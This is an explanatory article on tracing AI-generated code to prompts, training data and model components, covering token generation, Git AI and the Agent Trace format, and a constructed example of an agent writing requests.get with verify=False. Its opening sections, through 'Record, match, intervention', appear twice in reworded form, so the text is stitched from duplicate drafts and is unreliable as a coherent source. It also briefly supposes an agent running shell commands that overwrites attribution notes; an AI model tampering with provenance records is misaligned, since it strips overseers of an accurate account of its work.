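# Attributing AI-generated code to prompts, training examples and model components: what provenance tracing can and cannot establish

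## What it means to say where a piece of generated code came from

Code attribution means establishing where a piece of software came from. When a person typed the code, the answer is usually a name and a date, and sometimes a web page the person copied from. The answer has more parts when the code came from a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Someone made a request, and a tool passed it to the model together with other material, such as files from the project. The model then computed new code from this material, in a way shaped by its earlier training on existing code and prose. "Where did this line come from?" can be a question about any of these, and a correct answer about one often doesn't explain the others.

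AI companies report that AI now writes much of their code. Anthropic says its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to the stock-market listing filing cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), says in *Cloud Next ‘26* that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approve. Nobody outside the companies has checked these numbers. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus never defines a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Companies also measure different things. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, observes that some report new code, while others report shipped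 code or work that AI merely assisted. The share looks smaller outside these companies. Fortune (2026) cites a study in the journal *Science* that put it at about 29% for Python functions by US programmers on the code-hosting site GitHub.

Each of these percentages depends on a method for deciding which lines a model wrote. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which is unusually open about its method, gives an earlier figure of more than 80% of the lines that went into production in May 2026 and adds in a footnote that "our attribution pipeline has gaps". The remaining lines also include files that other software generated automatically. So even a company with full access to its own records cannot assume that a person wrote every line not attributed to Claude.

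### How a model produces a line of code

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each possible next token.

Training sets a model's weights. Developers first assemble a corpus, a large collection of text that usually includes a great deal of public source code. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) puts the size of FineWeb, one collection of web text, at up to 15 trillion tokens. A training program takes a passage from the corpus, has the model predict each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After enough passages, the model gives high probability to plausible continuations, including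 working code. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights using narrower material, such as sample requests with good answers, or the model's own attempts scored by whether the code passed its tests. Its effects therefore mix with those of the first stage.

Training keeps no record of which passages changed which weights. Hohensinner and colleagues note that the weights do not link back to the training data by default, and that the makers of the best-known models keep both the data and the training process secret.

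When somebody uses the finished model, the weights stay as they are. What varies is the context, meaning everything the model receives when it writes: the user's prompt, system instructions from the company that runs the tool, files, tool results and earlier messages. From the context the model computes probabilities for the next token, a sampling program picks one token according to those probabilities, the token joins the sequence, and the calculation runs again. If $x$ is the context, $\theta$ the weights and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ the tokens of the output, the probability of the whole output is

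$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid x,\theta)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid x,\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},\,\theta).$$

Each factor depends on the weights, the context and what the model has already written. Sampling is usually partly random, so the same context can produce different code on a second run. A claim about what caused a line is therefore best stated in terms of probability, such as how much more likely a particular file made that line.

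### Agents, sessions and Git

A coding agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The model's output can include tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format to open a file, run a command or edit text. The program carries them out, adds the results to the context and runs the model again until the task is finished. A session is one full run of this loop, and the session log stores, in order, its prompts, model messages, tool calls and edits. An agent therefore supplies much of its own context. If it opens a file at the third step, that file is part of the input from the fourth step on, and it is there because the model's earlier output included a call to open it.

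Most software projects keep their history in Git, a program that stores successive versions of a set of files. A developer saves changes as a commit, which is a snapshot of the project with an author's name, a date, a short message and a pointer to the previous commit. Git labels each commit with a hash, a fixed-length string computed from the commit's contents. Changing even one character of the contents changes the hash, so a hash identifies one exact version and exposes later tampering. It doesn't guarantee that the contents were true when they were recorded. For example, Git takes the author's name from a setting that any user can fill in with any name.

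The command `git blame` prints, beside each line of a file, the hash, author and date of the commit that last changed it. Programmers use it to find whom to ask about a puzzling line. If a developer commits an agent's code under her own name, `git blame` lists her as the author, until a colleague reindents the file and it lists the colleague instead. Git has no built-in field for the model, prompt or session that produced the code.

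### A constructed example

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a function that downloads a file, and the agent writes this:

```python
def download_file(url, path):
    response = requests.get(url, verify=False)
    with open(path, "wb") as f:
        f.write(response.content)
```

`requests` is a common Python library for fetching data over the web. When it connects to a secure address, it normally checks that a trusted authority issued the server's certificate and that the certificate belongs to that address. The setting `verify=False` turns this check off. The download still works, so the line is easy to overlook, but an attacker positioned between the two machines can pose as the server and send a different file.

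When the agent wrote the line, its context held the developer's request, a project instruction file (standing rules that the agent loads at the start of a session) and two existing source files. Both source files already call `requests.get` with `verify=False`, perhaps because someone once needed to reach an internal server whose certificate didn't come from a public authority. The instruction file contains a rule to follow the conventions of the existing code, but nothing about certificates.

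Most of the line needs little explanation, because a request for a download leads naturally to `requests.get(url`. After `url`, the model could have closed the bracket and left the certificate check on, but it added `verify=False`. A useful question about origin has to name that alternative: why did the model add this setting rather than none? The developer's request is a cause of the function, which would not exist without it, but the request may have had no effect on the setting.

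### Context, training examples, components

Attribution research has looked for the sources of a model's output in the context, the training data and the model's internal parts. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) use one notation for all three. For an output $f(x)$, a method may assign a score $\phi_i(x)$ to each piece $x_i$ of the input, $\psi_j(x)$ to each training example $x^{(j)}$, or $\gamma_k(x)$ to each component $c_k$. A component is a part of the model, such as a neuron (one small unit of the calculation) or an attention head (a unit that carries information from earlier tokens to the current position). Zhang, Han and colleagues argue that research communities that rarely read each other's work have been using much the same techniques on different objects.

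For the download function, attribution to context means asking whether the source files, the instruction file or the wording of the request raised the chance of `verify=False`. Attribution to training examples means asking which files in the corpus, or which fine-tuning examples, made the model prone to write the setting. Attribution to components means asking which parts of the model carried out the computation that favoured a comma over a closing bracket.

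These searches require very different resources. Anyone with the session log and access to the model can test how the context affected the code. Tracing code to training examples requires the corpus, and the most direct method also requires retraining the model without the example in question. Tracing it to model components requires the weights. For a closed commercial model, generally only the company that built it can do either kind of tracing.

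### Record, match, intervention

Evidence about origin also varies in strength. A record is data that a person or program wrote down at the time, such as a session log or a Git commit. A provenance record is one that identifies which person, tool, model or session produced the code. A complete session log would establish that a certain model wrote the line at a certain moment, and that the two source files were then in its context. As with any record, the log's reliability depends on who kept it, how completely, and whether anyone could alter it afterwards.

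A match means that the generated code resembles some other code. `verify=False` matches both source files, and a search of a public corpus would presumably find it many times. A short, conventional line like this matches many files whether or not any of them had a part in it, because the library offers only one usual way to write the setting. If a hundred lines agreed with a published file down to a misspelt comment, coincidence would be hard to believe. Even then, resemblance alone would not show whether the model met the passage in training, in the context, or in some third file from which both copies descend.

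In an intervention, the investigator changes one thing and looks at whether the output changes. One could remove `verify=False` from both source files, run the agent a hundred times and count how often the setting still appears. Only this kind of evidence bears directly on a counterfactual claim, a claim about what the model would have written had something been different. The investigator has to specify the change. Editing the two files so that they leave the check on could well have a larger effect than deleting them, because it gives the model a safe pattern to follow. With agents, the investigator also has to choose between two fair tests of different claims. One holds the session fixed up to the moment of writing and alters only the files in the context. The other restarts the whole session, in which case the agent may open other files and take different steps.

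Many attribution methods score importance without changing anything and observing the effect. Some, for example, use a gradient, the rate at which the output would respond to a very small change in some quantity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that score parts of an input, argues that most of them, including every gradient-based one, measure association relative to a chosen reference, and that the assumptions needed for a causal reading rarely hold. Such a score is best treated as a testable prediction about what an intervention would show.

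## What it means to say where a piece of generated code came from

Code attribution means establishing where a piece of software came from. When a person typed the code, the answer is usually a name and a date, and sometimes a web page the person copied from. The answer has more parts when the code came from a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Someone made a request, and a tool passed it to the model along with other material, such as files from the project. The model then turned this input into new code through a very long calculation, shaped by its earlier training on existing code and prose. "Where did this line come from?" can be a question about the request, the other material, the training or the calculation, and a correct answer about one often leaves the others open.

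Companies report that AI now writes much of their code. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its filing for a stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026 (Business Standard, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). Google's chief executive says in *Cloud Next '26* (Pichai, 2026) that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approve. These figures are hard to compare. Anthropic's filing does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes (Infobae, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, 2026). Companies also measure different things, with some reporting new code and others shipped code or work that AI merely assisted (Thubron, *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*). The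 share looks smaller outside the AI laboratories. Fortune (2026) cites a study in the journal *Science* that put it at about 29% for US Python functions on GitHub, a site that hosts much of the world's code.

Each of these percentages depends on a method for deciding which lines a model wrote. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an earlier figure, more than 80% of the lines that went into production in May 2026, and acknowledges in a footnote that "our attribution pipeline has gaps". The remaining lines also include files that other software generated automatically. So even a company with full access to its own records can't assume that a person wrote every line not attributed to Claude.

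### How a model produces a line of code

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. It is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every possible next token.

Developers set a model's weights by training it on a corpus, a large collection of text that usually includes a great deal of public source code. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of FineWeb, one collection of web text, as up to 15 trillion tokens. A training program takes a passage from the corpus, has the model predict each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After enough passages, the model gives high probability to plausible continuations, including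 working code. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on narrower material, such as sample requests with good answers, or the model's own attempts with a score for whether the code passed its tests. Because fine-tuning changes the same weights, its effects mix with those of the first stage.

Training does not record which passages changed which weights. As Hohensinner and colleagues note, the weights do not link back to the training data by default, and major developers keep the data and training process of their flagship models secret.

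When somebody uses the finished model, the weights stay as they are. What varies is the context, meaning everything the model receives when it writes: the user's prompt, system instructions from the company that runs the tool, files, tool results and earlier messages. From the context the model computes probabilities for the next token, a sampling program picks one token according to those probabilities, the token joins the sequence, and the calculation runs again. If $x$ is the context, $\theta$ the weights and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ the tokens of the output, the probability of the whole output is

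$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid x,\theta)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid x,\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},\,\theta).$$

Each factor depends on the weights, the context and what the model has already written. Sampling usually involves some chance, so the same context can yield different code on a second run. A claim about what caused a line is therefore, strictly, a claim about probability, such as how much a given file raised the chance of that line.

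### Agents, sessions and Git

A coding agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model's output can include tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format to open a file, run a command or edit some text. The program carries them out, adds the results to the model's context and runs the model again until the task is finished. One such run is a session, and the session log records its prompts, model messages, tool calls and edits in order. An agent thus supplies much of its own context. If it opened a file at the third step, that file is part of the model's input from the fourth step on because an earlier output included the call to open it.

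Most software projects keep their history in Git, a program that stores successive versions of a set of files. A developer saves changes as a commit, which is a snapshot of the project with an author's name, a date, a short message and a pointer to the previous commit. Git labels each commit with a hash, a fixed-length string computed from the commit's content. Changing even one character of the content changes the hash, so a hash identifies one exact version and exposes later tampering. But it doesn't guarantee that the content was true when it was saved. For example, Git takes the author's name from a setting that any user can fill in with any name.

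`git blame` prints, beside each line of a file, the hash, author and date of the commit that last changed it. Programmers use it to find whom to ask about a puzzling line. If a developer commits an agent's code under her own name, `git blame` shows her name, until a colleague reindents the file and commits the change under his. Git has no built-in field for the model, prompt or session that produced the code.

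### A constructed example

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a function that downloads a file, and the agent writes this:

```python
def download_file(url, path):
    response = requests.get(url, verify=False)
    with open(path, "wb") as f:
        f.write(response.content)
```

`requests` is a common Python library for fetching things over the web. When it connects to a secure address, it normally checks that a trusted authority issued the server's certificate for that address. Setting `verify=False` turns this check off. The download still works, so the line is easy to overlook, but an attacker between the two machines can pose as the server and send a different file.

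When the agent wrote the line, its context held the developer's request, a project instruction file (rules that the agent loads at the start of each session) and two existing source files. Both source files call `requests.get` with `verify=False`, perhaps because somebody once needed to reach an internal server whose certificate did not come from a public authority. The instruction file has a rule to follow the conventions of the existing code, but nothing about certificates.

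Most of the line needs little explanation, since a request for a download leads naturally to `requests.get(url`. After `url`, the model could have closed the bracket and left certificate checking on, but it added a comma and `verify=False` instead. A useful question about origin has to name that alternative by asking why the model added this setting rather than none. The developer's request is a cause of the function, which would not exist without it, but the request may have had no effect on the setting.

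### Context, training examples, components

Researchers have looked for the sources of a model's output in its context, its training data and its internal parts. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) puts these searches into one notation. For an output $f(x)$, a method may assign a score $\phi_i(x)$ to each piece $x_i$ of the input, a score $\psi_j(x)$ to each training example $x^{(j)}$, or a score $\gamma_k(x)$ to each component $c_k$. A component is a part of the model, such as a neuron (one small unit of the calculation) or an attention head (a unit that carries information from earlier tokens to the current position). The paper argues that separate research communities have applied much the same techniques to different objects.

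In the download function, attributing `verify=False` to context means asking whether the source files, the instruction file or the wording of the request made it more likely. Attributing it to training examples means asking which corpus files or fine-tuning examples made the model inclined to write it. Attributing it to model components means asking which parts of the model computed the preference for a comma over a closing bracket.

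Tracing generated code to its context, to training examples or to model components requires different resources. Anyone with the session log and access to the model can test how the context affected the code. Tracing code to training examples requires the corpus, and the most direct method also requires retraining the model without the example in question. Tracing it to components requires the weights. For a closed commercial model, generally only the company that built it has the corpus or the weights.

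### Record, match, intervention

One kind of evidence about origin is a record, meaning data that a person or program wrote down at the time, such as a session log or a Git commit. A record that identifies the person, tool, model or session that produced the code is a provenance record. A complete log of the session would establish that a certain model wrote the line at a certain moment, with the two source files in its context. How far a record can be trusted depends on who kept it, how complete it is, and whether anyone could have altered it afterwards.

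A match means that the generated code resembles some other code. `verify=False` matches both source files and presumably many others in a public corpus. A short, conventional line like this would match them whether or not any of them influenced it, because the library offers one usual way to write the setting. Coincidence is hard to believe when a hundred lines agree with a published file down to a misspelt comment. Even then, resemblance alone does not show whether the model got the passage from training or from the context.

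An intervention changes one thing to see whether the output changes. For example, one could remove `verify=False` from both source files, run the agent a hundred times and count how often the setting still appears. This kind of evidence bears directly on a counterfactual claim, which is a claim about what the model would have written had one thing been different. The investigator must specify what that difference is. Deleting the two files removes a bad pattern, while editing them to leave the check on also supplies a good one and could well have a larger effect. With agents, the investigator must also choose between two fair tests of different claims. One holds the session fixed up to the moment of writing and alters only the files in the context. The other restarts the whole session, in which case the agent may open other files and reach a different result.

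Many attribution methods produce scores without changing anything to test its effect. Some compute a gradient, the rate at which the output would respond to a very small change in some quantity, and use it to measure importance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that score parts of an input, warns against treating such scores as the results of an intervention. According to the survey, most of these methods, including every gradient-based one, measure association relative to a chosen reference, and a causal reading requires assumptions that rarely hold. Such a score is a prediction of what an intervention would show, and it still has to be tested.

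### Why a true record can leave the cause open

Even a complete and accurate session log for the download function can't establish whether the source files influenced the model's output. The log records the request, the instruction file, both source files and the line the model wrote. A reader would probably conclude that the model copied `verify=False` from the source files, and it may have. But it may instead have written the setting out of a habit acquired in training, and would have done so without those files. The log would be the same in either case.

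Suppose an investigator runs the agent many times with parts of the context missing and gets the following results. The numbers are invented.

| Context besides the request | Chance of `verify=False` |
|---|---|
| Instruction file and both source files | 90% |
| Instruction file and either one of the source files | 90% |
| Instruction file only | 10% |
| One or both source files, no instruction file | 10% |
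| Nothing else | 10% |

Removing either source file alone changes nothing, because the other still supplies the pattern. An investigator who tested the files one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Removing both lowers the chance of the line appearing by 80 percentage points. Removing only the instruction file also lowers it by 80 points, since in this imagined case the model copies the existing pattern only if there is a rule to follow it. The pair of source files and the instruction file are therefore each responsible for the whole effect. Their credit adds up to 160 points for an effect of 80 because the line needed both the rule and at least one example of the pattern.

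Zhang and colleagues describe the general problem that removing items one at a time misses interactions, both among training examples and among pieces of the input. One remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. It takes a weighted average of how much an item adds to each possible combination of the others. Here it gives the instruction file about 53 points and each source file about 13, and the rule guarantees that these shares sum to the total of 80. Deleting one source file causes no drop, so its 13 points don't predict the effect of deleting it. The computation also grows quickly, because $n$ items have $2^n$ combinations, and for training examples each combination requires another training run. Redundancy is also likely to be worse among training examples. If thousands of files in the corpus contain `verify=False`, they may matter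 a great deal together even if no single one does.

Credit overlaps in the same way between context, training and components. In the table, the model produces the setting 10% of the time without the files, and the files add 80 points. Those 80 points also depend on training, because an untrained model would not respond to an instruction file or continue a pattern. They depend on components too. If certain attention heads carry the pattern from the source files to the new line, switching those heads off might lower the chance to 10%, just as deleting the files does. Both drops would then measure the same influence at different points, and adding them together would count it twice. Dividing the line into a percentage due to context and a percentage due to training is a little like dividing the product 6 × 7 into a share due to the 6 and a share due to the 7, since each contribution depends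 on the other.

A project maintainer can still act on the finding about the context by correcting both source files or adding a rule about certificates. The model's developer can act on a finding about training by changing the fine-tuning examples so that the model leaves the certificate check on even where the surrounding code turns it off. Either change might stop the model from generating the line, and if one works, that doesn't show that the other addressed the wrong cause.

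## Git AI and Agent Trace: recording which session wrote each line

To investigate why an agent wrote `verify=False`, you first need to know that an agent wrote it and in which session. `git blame` shows neither. Git AI, an open-source Git extension, records both by collecting data from the coding agent as it works. The project's home page, *Track AI Code all the way to production*, lists Cursor, Codex, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Gemini and several other agents as supported.

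Git AI depends on coding agents to report their own edits. It generally doesn't inspect finished code for signs that a machine wrote it, and its technical documentation calls detecting AI code "an anti-pattern".

### From a tool call to a note

Git AI installs hooks in each supported agent, which are commands that run automatically before and after a tool call. After the agent edits or creates a file or runs a shell command, the hook starts `git ai checkpoint`. This command compares the project's files with their state at the previous checkpoint, marks the changed lines as AI-written, and records the agent, model and prompt with them. Lines that the developer typed between two agent edits go into a separate checkpoint labelled as human. The hook before the tool call presumably makes this possible by saving the developer's changes before the agent adds any. All checkpoints stay in a folder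 on the developer's machine until the next commit.

Suppose the developer in the download example types `import requests` at the top of `src/download.py`, and the agent then inserts the function at lines 12 to 15. One checkpoint assigns the import to the developer, and the next assigns the four lines to the session.

When she commits, Git AI combines the checkpoints into an authorship log and attaches the log to the commit as a git note. A git note is text that Git stores separately and files under the commit's hash, so adding one leaves the commit and its hash unchanged. Git AI keeps its notes under the name `refs/notes/ai` and copies them to and from the shared repository when a developer pushes or fetches code. The note for the download function would begin like this:

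```
src/download.py
  session_1 12-15
```

A block of JSON, a common text format for structured data, follows the line ranges. For each session, it lists the agent, the model, the human author and the address of the full session log, which is stored outside the note.

Git AI traces a line back using `git blame`, which finds the commit that last changed it. According to an early description of Git AI's method, `git blame` can also give the line's original position in that commit, which Git AI then looks up in the commit's note. A colleague who asks about `verify=False` months later still gets `session_1`, even if other people's additions have pushed the function down the file.

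### Commits that change their hash

Developers often reorganise their commits before sharing them. A rebase replays a series of commits on top of a newer version of the project, a squash combines several commits into one, and a cherry-pick copies a commit's changes to another line of development. All of these create commits with new hashes, but any existing notes remain attached to the old hashes.

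Git AI therefore watches for these operations and writes new notes, typically within 5 to 100 milliseconds. After a rebase, it copies the attributions that apply to the final changes. After a squash, it merges the notes of the combined commits. After a cherry-pick, it copies only the attributions for the inserted lines. Version 1.0 did this by running in place of the `git` command, while current versions run in the background.

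The documentation lists `git mv` (which moves or renames a file), `git filter-branch` (which rewrites past commits in bulk) and `git replace` (which makes Git substitute one stored object for another) as known gaps. A team that runs `git filter-branch` to strip a leaked password from old commits changes the hash of every commit from the first altered one onward, and may also lose the attributions. Merges made through a hosting website also need special treatment because they run on the host's computers rather than the developer's. Git AI's instructions for teams include adding automated workflows to their repositories, presumably to cover such merges.

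### Lost and mistaken attributions

Git AI relies on agents to report their edits, so changes to other companies' tools can break its tracking. Git AI's *Changelog* describes how GitHub's Copilot command-line program renamed its tools, the Codex desktop program sent tool names in an unfamiliar form, and Cursor added a new tool for applying edits. In each case, Git AI didn't recognise the calls and left AI edits untracked without warning. Lines with no AI mark can easily pass for ones a person typed, so faults like these make the human share of the code look too large. Code a developer pastes from a chat window presumably has the same effect, because no agent hook runs.

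Other faults credited AI with too much or lost information. Commits containing only human work received leftover prompt entries, and some rebases attached notes to unrelated merge commits. One outdated checkpoint entry could stop Git AI from writing notes for an entire commit. In repositories that receive about 1,000 commits an hour, developers' updates to the notes collided and some never arrived, so Git AI now offers a separate server for the notes. After some teams lost attributions under heavy load, its maintainers also rewrote the code that moves notes between commits and began testing it with random sequences of operations.

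The changelog lists these faults as fixed, but it can't include mistakes nobody has noticed. Under the question "How accurate is Git AI?", Git AI's home page describes the method but gives no error rate. Measuring one would require a set of commits whose true authorship had been established independently.

According to its home page, Git AI never uses heuristics to detect AI code, but the changelog contains an exception. Some agents commit directly under their own names, and if such a commit has no note, Git AI infers the tool from the author's email address or GitHub username. Researchers use similar labels to count AI-written code across public repositories.

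### From a session to a single message

According to Cunniffe's *Shipping Message-level Attribution*, the first version of Git AI's line lookup, in July 2025, tracked only the agent and the model. That autumn, Git AI began saving each session's transcript and linking it to the lines the agent produced, to preserve "the why behind every line".

Links to whole sessions proved too coarse. One session might produce 10,000 lines across dozens of files, all linked to the same transcript, which can run to tens of megabytes. From version 1.4.0 on, an entry in the note identifies a message as well as a session. The entry for the download function might be `session_1::msg_7 12-15`, which leads to the user's message, the model's recorded reasoning, the tool calls and the resulting edit.

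A link this narrow can miss relevant context. Suppose the agent opened the two existing source files while working on an earlier request in the same session. The files would still be in the context when the model wrote `verify=False`, but the link would lead only to a request for a download function and an edit, with no mention of the files. To test whether the files influenced the edit, an investigator needs the session from its beginning up to that edit.

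*The why behind every line* also claims more than is supported by other descriptions of the tool. *git ai*, a third-party page about it, says that authorship logs show what an AI wrote "but not why or how", and recommends pairing them with a transcript tool. A transcript adds the model's recorded reasoning, but it would take experiments to establish whether that reasoning actually led to the code.

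### Git AI joins OpenAI

By mid-September 2026, OpenAI, which makes Codex, had taken on Git AI's founders. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), which summarises a report from the news site The New Stack, says the founders joined the Codex team to build tools that show companies how agents perform and what they get for their spending. It is unclear whether OpenAI bought the company itself. The headline says OpenAI hired the founders, the summary says it "acquired" them, and a banner on Git AI's website says "Git AI is now part of OpenAI". None of these gives a price or an exact date.

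Git AI's command-line tool is still free and open source, so outsiders can examine how it assigns lines. But the people who built this tool for comparing coding agents now work for OpenAI, which sells one. Cunniffe wrote that Git AI does not train models and has made sure it has no right to use or sell its customers' data. OpenAI does train models, and Four Signals doesn't report whether the promise still applies to customers' session logs.

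### Agent Trace

A company that uses Git AI alongside similar tools may end up with records in different formats. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a common format. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, published the proposal in January as a request for comments, and it is still at version 0.1.0. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel, Google Jules and Git AI among the format's supporters. The consultancy Thoughtworks was more cautious in its own *Agent Trace* (2026), which rated the format "Assess" in April and reported early interest from teams. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* points out that Cursor's dashboard for the AI share of committed code is officially separate from the format. The dashboard calculates that share from signatures of individual changed lines.

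Agent Trace defines what a record contains and lets each tool decide where to store it. A record for the download function could look like this, with invented values:

```json
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "id": "7c1e0b52-3f4d-4a86-9b1e-2d5f60a7c913",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-01T09:30:00Z",
  "vcs": {
    "type": "git",
    "revision": "4b8d2f6a1c3e5079b8d2f6a1c3e50794b8d2f6a1"
  },
  "tool": { "name": "example-agent", "version": "2.1" },
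  "files": [{
    "path": "src/download.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "file:///home/dev/sessions/session_1.jsonl",
      "contributor": { "type": "ai", "model_id": "example/model-1" },
      "ranges": [{
        "start_line": 12,
        "end_line": 15,
        "content_hash": "murmur3:5a90c2e7"
      }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

The `vcs` field identifies the version-control system and the commit, and `tool` identifies the program that generated the record. For each file, the record groups line ranges by conversation, and a conversation can have an address and a contributor. The contributor's type can be `human`, `ai`, `mixed` or `unknown`. The `mixed` type covers both AI output that a person edited and human code that an AI edited, and no field records how much the person or the AI changed. Tools use `unknown` when they can't determine the origin.

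The Agent Trace specification requires each record to contain only a version, an identifier, a time and a list of files with their line ranges. Its shortest example records only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of one file, without naming a model, a commit or a conversation. The schema accepts only two-part version numbers such as 1.0, but the specification's complete examples use 0.1.0, so a program that enforced the schema would reject them.

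To find the conversation behind a line, a reader first runs `git blame`, or the equivalent in another version control system, to get the commit that last changed the line. The reader then looks up the trace record for that commit and file and finds the range that contains the line. If the record doesn't name a commit, this lookup fails unless the tool has linked the two somewhere else.

Cursor says explicitly that Agent Trace doesn't track legal ownership, assess code quality or record which training data influenced an output. Even a perfect record for `verify=False` therefore has no standard field for the training files that may have made the model more likely to write it.

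### One edit and one rebase

Suppose a second developer adds a time limit to the download by changing line 13 to `response = requests.get(url, verify=False, timeout=30)` and commits the result. `git blame` now assigns all of line 13 to his commit. The lookup finds either no trace record for that commit or one that names a human, so `verify=False` appears to come from a person who only added a timeout. A tool could label the line `mixed`, although the specification has no rule for how large an edit must be to need that label. The agent's record still exists under the earlier commit, and an investigator can find it by running `git blame` again on the version before the edit.

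He then rebases both commits onto a newer version of the project, in which colleagues have added 20 lines at the top of the file. The function moves to lines 32 to 35 and both commits get new hashes. `git blame` returns a hash that appears in no trace record. The tool has to correct both the hash and the line numbers in the old record, because lines 12 to 15 of the rebased file contain something else.

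The optional `content_hash`, a short string computed from the text of the range, can help with this. A tool can search the rebased copy of the agent's commit for four lines that give the same string, and will find them at lines 32 to 35. It won't find a match in the second developer's commit, because one of the four lines is different there.

Cursor has not yet decided how tools should handle rebases and expects different implementations to try different approaches. agentdiff, a tool that stores its data as Agent Trace records, identifies each record by its own `id` and treats the commit hash as extra information. The record therefore survives a rebase, but the tool still needs a way to find the right record for the new commit. Jujutsu, an alternative to Git, gives each change an identifier that stays the same through a rebase, which Cursor's specification uses in place of a commit hash.

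### Code from an agent's scripts

Agents also write code indirectly, by running scripts or commands that generate files. Agent Trace says that such code should still count as the agent's, but lets each tool choose how to track it. It suggests saving copies of the files before and after the script runs and attributing the differences to the agent. If a developer edits one of those files while the script is running, a simple comparison would attribute her changes to the agent too.

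Git AI also counts the output of commands an agent runs as the agent's. If an agent runs a command that generates a database migration (a file of instructions for changing a database's structure), Git AI links the file to the session and to the exact command. That correctly identifies who caused the file to exist, but the model may not have chosen any of its lines. Reformatting is harder to classify, because an agent that runs an automatic formatter over a hundred old files changes thousands of lines whose substance came from other people. A tool's designers have to decide whether that counts as writing.

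### Who can write or change a record

Both kinds of record usually begin with data that an agent program supplies about itself, such as the model's name. After a change to Copilot, sessions in one editor did not show the correct model until Git AI updated its software. Someone reading only the notes would have had no obvious way to spot the error.

Notes are also easy to alter, because anyone who can update a repository's notes can change or delete an attribution without changing the commit or its hash. Git keeps a history of changes to notes, which exposes careless tampering, but a person with enough access, or an agent running shell commands under that person's account, can overwrite that history too.

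Agent Trace has no standard field for a signature, and its `content_hash` gives little protection against forgery, at least in the form that the examples use. Those hashes are eight hexadecimal digits from murmur3, a function built for speed rather than security. Eight digits allow $2^{32}$ values, or about 4.3 billion, so an ordinary computer can try enough variants of a piece of code to find one that matches a given hash. Hashes can also match by accident, and with about 77,000 different ranges, there is an even chance that at least two share a hash. A tool that uses the hash to find moved code should therefore compare the text itself before it accepts a match.

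A digital signature would give stronger protection. The signing program computes a value from the record and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that record. agentdiff signs its records when the agent writes the code, and its documentation calls the result "durable evidence". The signature makes later changes detectable, but it doesn't show that the record was true when it was signed. If the key is on the developer's laptop, she can sign a false record, and so can any program with access to the key. The agent's vendor could hold the key instead, but then outsiders would have to trust the vendor.

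Separate signatures also don't reveal whether a record is missing. Each record can include the hash of the one before it, as Git commits do, so that removing a record from the middle breaks the chain. Removing the most recent records would still leave a valid chain, and detecting this would require a copy of the latest hash kept by someone else. A draft specification for verifiable agent conversations covers the session record itself, which matters more for questions about cause than a signed list of line numbers.

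### Deleted conversations and secrets

A trace record can link to a conversation but doesn't contain it. If somebody deletes the conversation, the record may still show which tool and model produced lines 12 to 15, but readers can no longer use it to find the request or the files that the agent opened. The standard format also has no hash of the conversation, so even if the transcript is still available, readers can't use the record to check whether anyone has altered it.

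Git AI's notes have the same weakness. The session logs they point to may be on the developer's machine, on Git AI's servers or in her employer's storage, and a log on a laptop can be lost with the laptop. Vendors' logs may not last either. Git AI's *Codex Analytics shows you what AI costs*, a marketing page, says that audit logs from OpenAI's Compliance API last 30 days. A disabled certificate check could easily go unnoticed for longer.

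Keeping every log is risky because a session can contain anything the agent reads, including passwords, access keys and customers' personal data, and anything in a shared Git repository spreads to other people's copies. Git AI has stored sessions outside Git since version 1.0.0, partly to prevent such leaks. On its team platform, only the person who created a session can read the raw transcript. gitvow, a similar tool for Claude Code, removes sensitive text before it puts a session note into Git, and exports the complete transcript only when a person asks. Agent Note uses hooks to save the conversation and pushes a note for each commit along with the code.

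These precautions can hinder a later investigation. A colleague who finds `verify=False` may learn which session wrote it but lack permission to read the session. With a redacted transcript, she could read most of it, but a faithful rerun requires the exact context the model received, including any system instructions the transcript omits. Replacing an access key with a dummy of the same length would probably make little difference to the rerun. But if the redaction removed the lines of a source file that call `requests.get`, a rerun could wrongly suggest that the file did not influence the setting.

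## A census of public repositories: finding AI-written code when records are missing

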